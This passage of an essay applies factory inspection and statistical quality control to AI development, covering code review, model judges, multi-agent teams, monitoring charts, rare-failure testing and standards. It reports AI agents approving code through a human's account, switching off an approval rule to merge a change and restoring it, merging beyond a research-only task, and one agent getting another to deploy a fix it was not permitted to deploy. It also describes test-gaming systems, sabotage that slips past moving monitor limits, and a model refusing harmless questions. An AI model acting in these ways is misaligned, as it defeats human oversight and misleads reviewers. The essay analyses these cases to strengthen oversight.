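Until then, OpenAI's safety tests could block a release mainly over harm that a malicious user might do with the model. The company had used its tests of the model's own misbehaviour, such as deception, more to track progress. The expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o were therefore one consideration among several. OpenAI wrote that "we decided" to launch, but did not say who decided or whom the testers reported to.

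Those details mattered a lot in factories. If a tester's manager is also responsible for the launch date, the tester is in the same position as the Springfield inspectors who worked under the foremen. OpenAI's new rule defines what can count as a reason to stop a launch, but someone still needs the authority to apply it.

Companies often try to ensure that code is inspected independently by requiring a second person to approve it. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) shows how AI agents can satisfy this rule without a second person looking at the code. Manji is the technical lead at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes software for analysing loans. A change could enter the main version of the company's code only after it had passed an automated test and someone other than its author had approved it. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 changes that the rule covered met both conditions. But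 for 71 of them, or 27%, the only valid approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account. Agents had also helped to write at least 57 of those 71 changes.

Manji had made some of these decisions himself and left others to the agents, but he kept no record of which were which. GitHub, which stored the code, recorded every approval as his. Like a lead seal on cloth, an approval did not show how carefully anyone had checked the work.

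The agents could also switch off the rule. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change, and restored the rule ten seconds later. In August an agent told only to do research had merged two changes, and the team found out by chance. The evidence comes from one startup with three engineers, as described by the person whose account the agents used. But any company whose agents work through employees' accounts could have the same problem. Manji recommends giving agents their own identities, counting only people's approvals, and keeping agents away from the settings that control the rule. Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI had not done so.

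### More code than people can read

Even an independent inspector needs enough time to check the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers as they adopted successive AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone. Developers using all of these tools saved 180% more batches of changes, but released only 30% more software. The economists attribute the difference to the steps people still do, including review.

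Studies disagree about the quality of agent-written code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 changes proposed by agents with 4,027 proposed by people, all from public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Within 90 days, developers had undone 11.5% of the accepted changes from people, 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex, and 14.5% of those from an agent named Devin. The rates for the other three agents were close to the human rate.

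Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code in 182 projects over a later period, from May 2025 to May 2026. Developers and agents changed or deleted agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones, but they changed or deleted agent-written lines to correct a problem at a 46% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of the agent-written lines and 2.7% of the human-written ones. Agent-written code also triggered about 1.5 times as many serious security warnings per line. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found a similar pattern. The odds of a confirmed fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for human ones, and about 70% of those fixes came from the same agent that had made the original change.

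These results conflict less than they seem to. Reversing a change is drastic, and a team may prefer to repair an agent's code. The studies also cover different months and mixes of tools, and none assigned tasks at random, so agents may have received easier or better-described work. The later studies focus more on repairs, which are much more common than reversals, and suggest that agents' code needs somewhat more fixing.

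A modest difference per line can still overwhelm a team that produces much more code. A team that triples its output and needs 50% more fixes per line has 4.5 times as many fixes to make. The software company Honeycomb went from merging about 30 changes on its busiest weekdays to about 74, while AI came to write more than 80% of its new code. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes. The average change was therefore about as safe as before, but the company had more incidents to handle.

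Reviewing code changes probably helps, but the evidence is weak. In Xia and Miller's data, an increase of ten percentage points in the share of changes a project accepted without review was associated with about 6% more maintenance of agents' code relative to human code. However, projects that skip review may be careless in other ways too, and the model's six project characteristics explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

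The usefulness of review also depends on what the reviewer does. One of Manji's two engineers reported usually reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line" and relying on agents for the rest. Both engineers thought review was useful when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real financial data, but added little when they only confirmed what the automated tests had already shown.

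Anthropic sorts its code by risk to decide where to use its reviewers, according to its deputy chief information security officer (Clinton, *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*). People must approve changes to the most critical code. Agents can approve some other changes, and people check a sample of those approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones. Springfield sorted its rifle parts similarly in 1944. Anthropic also tests its AI reviewers. People must approve a new reviewer's comments until they trust it, and the security team tries to slip malicious changes past it.

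### Models that check other models

If people cannot read everything, models could do most of the reading. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review is no longer worth the time it takes, because developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on it and agents leave fewer and fewer faults that only a person would catch. This is a position paper, and its conclusion depends on which faults the agents miss.

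At Anthropic, several agents review each change, and each agent looks for one kind of problem. The share of changes that receive substantial comments rose from 16% to 54%. Clinton estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website. The agents must also write a proof of each fault they report, which reduces false alarms but does not help find faults that no agent notices.

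Adding more checkers is an obvious response. If two inspectors each miss one bad lock in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. But two inspectors with the same training may overlook the same things. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both checkers accept the same false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)),

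where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both shares are 10% and the correlation is 0.36, the two checkers will accept the same false claim about 4.2% of the time instead of 1%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to about 3.3%.

The researchers found much the same in pairs drawn from 15 models. They trained simple detectors to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of detector, shared acceptance rose slightly. More accurate checkers helped more than more varied ones.

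They also found a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If both models accept a claim and its opposite, both must be wrong about one of the two. But this method cannot catch the error if both models consistently accept a false claim and reject its opposite.

Larger panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, the panel was therefore equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right only 91% of the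 time. The same measure for human judges came to about 5.8 votes.

Some of those errors may be reasonable disagreements about ambiguous sentences. Panels can also help more than they did in this test. *SynthAVE* (2026) used models to check product data. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed each individual judge.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincided more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. None of these experiments tested code review, so the figures may differ there. But they make it hard to accept Clinton's claim that Anthropic's narrow review agents "do not share biases and blindspots", at least if the agents run on the same model. Giving each agent a different question helps, because one may look for a fault that the others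 were never asked about, but not if the model cannot recognise that fault at all.

### A team in which nobody answers for the whole

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that teams of AI agents are often less safe than a single agent. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models on tasks where safety conflicted with a business goal, comparing a single agent with a team running on the same model.

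In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The researchers deliberately made it impossible to meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, and treating 27 and discharging the other 73 costs an average of $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to miss, and a higher safety score meant they had caught more cases.

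The standard team had eight coding agents and a manager agent that divided the work into eight parts. Each version of the experiment ran about 30 times per model. On Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases the team caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points on two other models and five or less on the remaining two.

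The researchers then tried to close the gap. Having the coders review each other's work did not reliably close it, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety was also unreliable. A group chat helped only partly, and only with some models.

Naming a safety lead worked better. The manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program and let that coder change any file. Across the models, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 points over the standard team, though the effect was uneven. A safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, added 15 points on its own. Combining the two added 32 points and was the only arrangement that reliably brought every model's team back to the single agent's level.

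To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' records. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the assembled program, to notice that it endangered patients, and to try to fix it once they noticed. These three behaviours together accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The safety document seems to have worked differently, by making each coder more cautious about its own part.

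A second task, a news recommender that had to weigh misinformation against page views, showed the same result more weakly. On this task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models instead of the largest. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave by testing the model alone or by testing a team on a different task.

The study covered only Claude models, and two of its four authors work at Anthropic. It also treats the single agent's choice as the right one, although a program that catches more sepsis costs more money. Still, telling every agent to look after safety and giving one agent the job had strikingly different results. The safety lead resembles the locksmith more than the factory inspector, because it can fix the problems it finds.

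### Harm before the final test

All of these checks happen after the model or code is made. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, argues that this is too late for advanced AI. A faulty brake line endangers the public only once the car is on the road, so the maker can test it before then. Korzekwa gives two reasons why the same approach would fail for AI.

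Nobody can yet reliably judge from tests how a finished AI system will behave in use. Korzekwa cites a simulated robot whose trainers rewarded it when it seemed to grasp an object. It learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. In a different experiment, a researcher used a test environment to try to remove digital organisms that reproduced too quickly. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing while it lasted.

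The other reason is that a capable system could do harm while its developers are still training or testing it. It might copy itself over the internet, exploit a hardware flaw or manipulate the people working on it. This concern depends on the disputed premise that systems good at planning will tend to seek influence beyond their assigned task.

A milder version of the argument does not need that premise, because companies already use their own models for real work. An incident-response agent at Anthropic had no permission to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent, which could write code, to deploy one. A human reviewer stopped the change. A test before public release would have come too late to prevent a fault like this, since the agent was already working inside the company. Korzekwa accepts that product-safety rules may be useful alongside other measures.

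Futurium's *You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, an article on the European Commission's discussion site, bases a related argument on Deming's advice to stop depending on inspection. It argues that evaluations, output filters and deliberate attacks on a model all deal with faults that training has already produced. The number of users also grows much faster than anyone's capacity to inspect. The article proposes stabilising the model's internal state during training and use. Its author is developing a product meant to do this, but gives no results for it.

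A reader replied in April 2026 that mature industries combine careful design with monitoring and later oversight. That is closer to what Deming did, since sampling remained one of his methods. His approach also assumed that someone could trace a fault to its cause. An engineer can see that a cutting tool is blunt, but OpenAI could only suggest which changes had made GPT-4o flatter its users.

### Checking while the work is under way

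Factories inspected goods during production as well as at the end, and AI developers can do the same with models. Training a large model can take weeks or months, and developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. They can evaluate each checkpoint, look for sudden changes, and go back to an earlier copy if necessary. If OpenAI had had a sycophancy test in April 2025, running it as each change was added might have shown when the sycophancy began.

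Such a check poses a risk that factory gauges mostly did not. If developers use its results to train the model, the model may learn to satisfy the check instead of behaving well, as the robot did with its camera. Developers therefore need to keep some tests out of training.

Code can be checked while an agent is still writing it. At Anthropic, Claude reviews its code for security problems as it writes, and when an agent discovers a new kind of bug, the company adds guidance to the instructions that later agents read. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (Garousi, 2026) reports that defects became less frequent at a large software company after its developers began receiving feedback based on past bugs. The study had no comparison group, so something else may have caused the decline. Instructions alone are weak protection. Technical mechanisms fully enforced only three of the 45 standing corrections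 that Manji's team wrote for its agents.

Tests at the end are still useful because they can check the combined model, which does not exist earlier. They also let people who did not train the model examine it with questions it has not seen. If they find a serious fault, the company can still withhold the model. After release, a company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone in about a day, as OpenAI did, whereas a lock maker would have to recall every lock. Replacing the model limits the damage from a fault like flattery, but it does not help once a company has published the weights.

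## Can statistical quality control be applied to AI?

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering model in about a day, but only after people had noticed the flattery. Control charts are meant to reveal such problems sooner, and AI companies have plenty of answers to chart. But a chart's limits are meaningful only if certain assumptions hold. Shewhart could check those assumptions in a telephone factory, but software engineers were already having trouble with them decades ago.

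### An earlier attempt with ordinary software

In the 1980s Harlan Mills and his colleagues at IBM devised Cleanroom, a software development method named after the dust-free rooms of hardware makers and described in *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987). One group wrote the program in stages and another tested it. The testers first described how people would use the finished program, for example with nine balance enquiries for every new account, and then drew test cases at random in those proportions. According to *Cleanroom Software Certification*, the idea came from industries that certify a product by testing random samples under conditions like those of real use. From the failures in the Cleanroom tests, the testers could estimate how often the program would fail for its users. Testing only suspicious cases may catch more faults, but it doesn't support that estimate.

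Control charts came into software through capability maturity models, which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University began publishing in the late 1980s. These ranked organisations on five levels, from chaotic to continually improving, and the fourth level required statistical management. One edition defined this as finding the special causes of variation and keeping performance within set limits, as slides by Raczynski (2007) show. A team might chart how many faults its reviewers found per thousand lines of code.

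Some teams reported success. Weller (2000), in *Practical applications of statistical process control*, used inspection and test data to predict what the quality of a major software release would be after it shipped, and concluded that the methods could repay their cost. But this was a company's account of its own project, and the critics thought such cases were exceptional.

In *Point/Counterpoint* (Weller, Card and colleagues, 2008), an exchange in the magazine IEEE Software, Ed Weller and David Card defended control charts for key steps in software development, under the right conditions. Bob Raczynski and Bill Curtis replied that software data violate the method's assumptions, because the tasks mix different levels of skill, complexity and project conditions. Programmers seldom write the same thing twice, unlike a lock factory that cuts the same pin ten thousand times. If one part of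 a program has twenty faults and the next has four, the first may have been harder to write, and control limits calculated from both don't fit either part.

For most projects the critics had the better argument. The charts did not last as well as the five levels. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, find the same progression of levels in recent models of how organisations adopt AI, and think it survives largely because executives find a single scale easy to grasp. Cleanroom did not become standard practice either, and a collection that opens with Linger's overview of the method also lists an article called "Why Isn't Cleanroom the Universal Software Development Methodology?" But testers kept the idea of sampling from expected use, and any claim about how often an AI system fails depends on it.

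AI also removes one of the difficulties the critics raised. A programming team wrote each part of a program once, but a company can give a model the same task a thousand times and compare the results.

### What counts as a bad answer

A lock pin can be checked against a single tolerance, but a reply to a patient can be accurate and impossible to understand, or clear and kind but wrong about the dose. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025), a proposal for monitoring AI in health care, therefore uses several measures, including the percentage of factual errors in an expert-scored sample and the amount of stigmatising language. The priorities differ by task because sorting patients' messages and rewriting discharge instructions can go wrong in different ways.

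A defence software architect told Bosch and colleagues that he could accept changes in an AI system's wording as long as the facts were correct, but that his customers struggled to define how much variation was acceptable. Until they define it, two inspectors can disagree about the same answer without either making a mistake.

Experts are slow and expensive, so companies often use another model as the judge, but the judge also makes errors. Suppose 1% of answers are bad, and the judge catches nine bad answers in ten but wrongly fails 2% of the good ones. It will fail about 2.9% of all answers, and more than two thirds of those will be good. If the true rate of bad answers doubles to 2%, the share it fails will rise only to about 3.8%.

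A chart still works if these errors stay the same from day to day, but replacing the judge with a newer model can cause a false alarm, just as a stricter inspector can. The company can guard against this by keeping a few hundred answers that experts have scored and testing every new judge on them, much as Springfield's laboratory checked its gauges.

With agents, the judge may also check the wrong thing. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026), a research note on responsibility for AI-written software, gives the example of university enrolment software. A test that checks only the confirmation screen will pass even if the software never stores the enrolment.

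### Whether answers form a batch

Camargo distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that made it. Reviewing one program provides evidence about that program. To measure how reliably a model produces good programs, developers have to record the whole set-up, including the model's instructions and tools, run it repeatedly, and judge every result by the same outside criteria. Camargo's note reports no experiments, but its logic is the same as Shewhart's. Camargo also warns that "a probabilistic generator does not make unrelated programs a homogeneous production batch".

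A control chart can be misleading when the mix of requests changes, even if the model's accuracy on each type of question stays the same. Suppose a model gets 1% of text questions and 10% of picture questions wrong, and one question in ten includes a picture. The overall error rate is 1.9%. If the share of questions with pictures doubles to one in five, the rate rises to 2.8%. With a large enough sample, this rise will trigger an alarm, and engineers will look for a fault in the model even though it hasn't changed.

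One remedy for a changing mix of requests is Shewhart's practice of grouping measurements that come from the same conditions. A company can keep one chart for pictures and another for text. When data are scarce, *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes grouping requests with similar meanings, and notes that this assumes the requests in a group are equivalent. Another remedy is to ask the same set of questions every day, which keeps the mix constant but limits the chart to those questions.

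The calculations behind the lock chart also assumed that faults in one lock were independent of faults in the next. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that this assumption is hard to justify for a model in use, because people adapt their questions to its previous answers and its tools feed results back to it. An early misunderstanding can lead to errors throughout a conversation.

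Correlated errors can greatly reduce the information in a sample. If an auditor takes ten answers from each of 20 conversations, and the errors within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3, the formula that Kohli applied to panels of judges gives an effective sample size of 200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 54 independent answers. Control limits calculated for 200 would be about half as wide as they should be, so chance alone would cause frequent alarms. Taking one answer from each of 200 conversations would largely avoid the problem. Xie instead suggests scoring whole interactions and adjusting the statistics for the dependence.

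### Right once, or right every time

The best evidence on repeated runs comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models six times on each of 544 questions. Most people can answer the questions. Typical tasks are counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them, or following an arrow. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that change a name, the order of the clauses or the layout of a picture.

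On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which requires sixteen right answers in a row. By this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get sixteen in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is higher because a model's errors cluster on particular questions. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Engineers can't distinguish the two kinds from a single run. A question the model always gets wrong gives them something definite to investigate, while one it sometimes gets right may only need several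 tries and a vote.

Small differences on one try became large ones over sixteen. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers but 29.4 points behind on complete families. Some of that gap depends on what counts as a defect. Opus 5.5 sometimes refused to answer harmless questions, and its score for complete families would have been 67.4% instead of 63.0% if refusals had counted as correct.

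The results are a problem for sorting requests into equivalent classes. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The other three questions produced only 11 wrong answers in 324 runs, so an auditor who sampled only those three would have thought the whole class was safe.

These scores are not error rates for ordinary use, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of a group of slightly older models had failed it. As Camargo notes, failures that people find by looking for them do not show how common failures are. People would not have scored 100% either. Individual human raters got 90.8% of the original questions right, and nobody asked them the same question four times. The exam is much better evidence that single-try scores hide inconsistency than of how often models make simple mistakes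 at work.

### Limits for a process that keeps moving

A deployed model may never have the stable period that a control chart's limits depend on, because its developer updates it, its users change, and the documents it searches are revised. Xie treats monitoring as detecting a change in a stream of scores. A program tracks how far recent scores have moved from their usual level and raises an alarm when that measure passes a threshold chosen to keep false alarms rare. The company might then send more answers to human reviewers or suspend a feature. Xie describes a framework but reports no trial of it.

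*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tries Shewhart's charts on a simulated group of agents. Five agents, each with its own memory, questioned one another about 50 topics. The right answers on ten of these topics changed from time to time, so the agents had to keep learning. The paper reduces the group's state at each step to a single number and plots it.

When the researchers fixed the limits using an early period, the agents' ordinary learning moved the line outside them and caused repeated false alarms. Recalculating the limits from the latest 200 steps mostly avoided this. The researchers then made one agent replace up to 75% of its answers with a stock phrase. The chart detected this sabotage when it built up over 10 steps, but mostly missed it when it built up over 800, because the limits moved along with it. During the slower attack, the other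 agents' accuracy declined gradually and settled at a lower level than after the sudden one.

Helm and colleagues suspect that every monitor must choose between fixed limits, which penalize learning, and moving limits, which a patient attacker can get past. Their charts also had an advantage over live ones, because the method placed each point using data from the entire run, including later steps.

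A company can use more than one kind of limit. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* proposes storing a model's answers at release and measuring how far later answers have moved from either those or the previous period's. Comparing with the previous period catches sudden changes, and comparing with the release answers catches slow ones. Both comparisons measure only how much the answers changed, so someone must still decide whether they got worse.

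### Would a chart have caught Anthropic's faults?

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults in the company's computer systems that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers set up for much longer texts. On 25 August, a wrong setting began to cause Thai or Chinese characters in some English answers and errors in some code. A third fault, introduced at about the same time, sometimes made the software overlook the most probable next token.

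On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more of them to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misdirected. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, and about 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message misdirected. The first fixes came on 2 September, four weeks after the first fault.

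Anthropic ran evaluations throughout, but they "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison, 2025), partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different machines. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for the detailed reports that helped it find the faults.

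Plotting those evaluation scores on a chart would not have helped, because the line would have stayed flat. A chart of the rate of bad answers customers received might have done better, depending on the sample size. Suppose 2% of Sonnet 4's answers were normally bad, and the wrong servers gave 20% bad answers. In the first three weeks, the overall rate would have been 2.14%. With Shewhart's limits, a sample would need about 85,000 answers to have an even chance of showing the difference. In the worst hour, the rate would have been about 4.9%, and roughly 210 answers would have been enough for an even chance. So a chart of all answers together would probably have signalled at the end of August, when users were already complaining loudly.

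Charting each group of servers separately could have revealed the fault much faster. On the same assumptions, a sample of 50 answers from the misused servers would have contained about ten bad ones. Four would have been enough to trigger a signal, so the chance of missing the fault would have been under 1%. Engineers would have needed to divide the answers by server group beforehand, but a factory that suspects a fault in its machines charts each one separately, and servers are an obvious equivalent.

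The stray characters were even easier to catch. A program can count Thai letters in answers to English questions without a judge, and the normal number is close to zero, so a chart would probably have shown the problem within hours. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters before it deploys changes, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems customers use. The third fault was harder to catch because the same request could work once and fail the next time.

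According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, complaints in early March 2026 were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Control limits are designed to make that distinction, provided that the company has a steady record of past complaints. Anthropic eventually traced the trouble to three changes. One, introduced on 16 April, was an instruction to keep answers short. It had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed it on 20 April.

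A three-point drop is difficult to detect. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an outside tracker that gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. With 50 tasks, the success rate has to move by about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 350 it has to move by 4.8 points, and with 1,400 by 2.3. The instruction was in use for four days, or 200 of the tracker's tasks, so the drop would have been too small to distinguish from chance, and the tracker would have needed most of a month to detect it.

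Measuring how an agent works can reveal a change sooner than counting its successes. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Each session provided about 34 observations instead of a single pass or fail. Shewhart similarly estimated a metal's strength from its hardness. But editing sooner is not a defect in itself, so someone still has to show that it is associated with worse code.

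### Failures too rare to test for

All these methods work best on faults that are fairly common. Dodge and Romig ruled out sampling for faults so serious that none should get through, and some AI failures are that serious. Testers can still use a test that finds no failures to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

If a model fails at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which *n* trials would produce no failures only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−*pn*) to 0.05 gives *pn* = 3.0, so the bound is about 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To show that it is below one in a million, they need about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7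 million in all.

An expert who spent one minute on each answer would take about 25 working years to check three million. A model could check them faster, but if it wrongly failed one good answer in 10,000, people would have to investigate 300 false alarms. The trials must also resemble real use, as Cleanroom's did, but nobody has a complete list of what people will ask a chatbot.

Even a successful test might not be enough. If people used the model a billion times a day, a failure rate of one in a million would mean a thousand failures daily. That would hardly matter if the failures were misspelt names, but it would if they were wrong doses of medicine.

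The software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the general argument in 1993, about safety-critical software. If somebody starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is about *t*/(*t* + *s*). After a year without failure, the chance of a second such year is about one half, and the chance of another thousand is about one in a thousand. Testing alone therefore cannot justify confidence that a program will run without failure for much longer than it was tested.

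For the most dangerous faults in aircraft, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) cites a required failure rate of below one in a billion per hour. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 34 years with 10,000 machines running day and night. Engineers instead rely on knowing how the software works. They list the hazards, write requirements to deal with them, and check the code against those requirements by review, analysis and testing.

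According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident in a modern aircraft has come from software that failed to do what its requirements said. The software-related accidents came from bad requirements, as in the Boeing 737 crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. With machine learning, engineers do not understand the system in enough detail to reason this way. They can only use random tests and deliberate attacks, which Bloomfield and Rushby think give very low confidence. A car-software architect told Bosch and colleagues that the field lacks the tools to show that an AI system meets the architect's target of one failure in 100 million hours.

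Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a "guard", a simpler program that checks the AI system's output before it takes effect. If the model made a dangerous error once in a thousand answers, and the guard missed one error in a thousand, only one answer in a million would do harm. Confirming each rate would take a few thousand trials, but each trial of the guard requires an error, and the model would need to give three million answers to make 3,000 of them. Testers could invent errors instead, but a guard might catch the invented ones and miss the real ones.

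Guards are therefore most useful when engineers can verify them without statistics. For example, engineers can check every line of a short program that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum, but nobody can write such a rule for flattery or bad legal advice.

Evidence accumulates much faster once a model is on the market. A model used a billion times a day reaches three million uses in less than five minutes, and it soon goes through more trials than any laboratory could run. But these trials are evidence only if someone finds out which ones failed, and a person who gets a wrong but plausible answer has no reason to report it.

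## Which outside checks could work for AI companies?

If a chatbot's users do not notice its wrong answers, only the company that runs it can count them, and it may not want to publish the result. Buyers of factory goods had the same problem and came to rely on standards, outside inspectors, insurance and the law. Each of these worked only under certain conditions, and AI companies meet some of those conditions much better than they meet others.

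### Standards for how a company works

ASME's boiler code could limit pressure because engineers already knew how to calculate when a shell would burst. A standard for how a product behaves needs that kind of knowledge and a test that others can repeat. Much less is needed for a standard on a company's procedures, since an auditor can check compliance by reading records and talking to staff. So far, AI has standards for companies' procedures but hardly any usable ones for what models do.

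The main standard for procedures is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It does for AI what ISO 9001 does for quality in general. To meet it, a company must decide who is responsible for its AI systems, assess their risks, consider how they could affect people, keep records and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor can then certify the company. Anthropic, for example, announced its certificate in January 2025.

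Like ISO 9001, the standard largely leaves the company to decide how good its products should be. In April 2025, OpenAI had an elaborate release procedure but no test for flattery, so an auditor who checked only whether staff had followed the procedure would have found nothing wrong.

Article 17 of the EU AI Act imposes a similar duty. Anyone who provides a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must have a written quality management system that covers design, data, testing before and after release, the reporting of serious incidents, and who is responsible for what. The duty depends on how the system is used, so it applies to a company that sells a recruitment tool built on a general model. The Act has separate rules for the general model itself. Providers of high-risk systems must write down how and how often they will test, but Article 17 doesn't set a passing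 score. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider checks its own compliance, without an outside body.

European standards committees are writing a standard to support Article 17, known in draft as prEN 18286. They did not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, which lets a company weigh AI risks against its own goals, whereas the Act is concerned with people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Once the European Commission formally recognises such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal duty. The Commission originally wanted its AI standards by April 2025, but prEN 18286 did not go out for public comment until that October. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of them, to December 2027 at the latest, because the standards were not ready.

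### Standards for how a model behaves

ISO/IEC 25059, also from 2023, covers the product and lists qualities that an AI system should have, such as robustness and transparency. *Challenges and Contributions in Quality of AI-Based Software* (Hamdani, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of AI quality. The largest group, 13 studies, dealt mainly with the shortcomings of existing quality models such as this one. Researchers complained that the standard has no metrics or thresholds, gives no specific test methods for its main qualities, and does not cover everything the EU AI Act requires.

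A standard could set thresholds for narrow faults, such as stray Thai letters in English answers. Broader qualities are harder to standardise, partly because a test can stop working once it is published. ASME could publish its boiler formula because makers who followed it built stronger boilers, but a developer who trains a model on published test questions raises its score and may not improve the model. A standard for behaviour may therefore have to specify how testers should write new questions instead of giving a fixed list.

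Setting such standards now and waiting to set them both carry risks. The usual objection to setting them now is that nobody knows enough to write them, and that a bad rule can last as long as Whitworth's screw thread did. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an "evidence dilemma" and presents SB 53, California's law on frontier AI (the most advanced models), as a way to ease it. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and gives public bodies the means to check. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks.

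In 1882, Britain's Parliament required boiler owners to report explosions but did not require them to accept inspection. Such reports can show later rule-makers which faults matter, but they depend on people noticing failures, and a boiler explosion is much easier to notice than a wrong answer from an AI. The Carnegie report says California must ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

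### What METR could see at Anthropic

An outside inspection is useful if the inspectors can see what they need and have a method that would find a serious fault. The best recent test of both conditions for AI is METR's review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) describes a 186-page report by Anthropic that covers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

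METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

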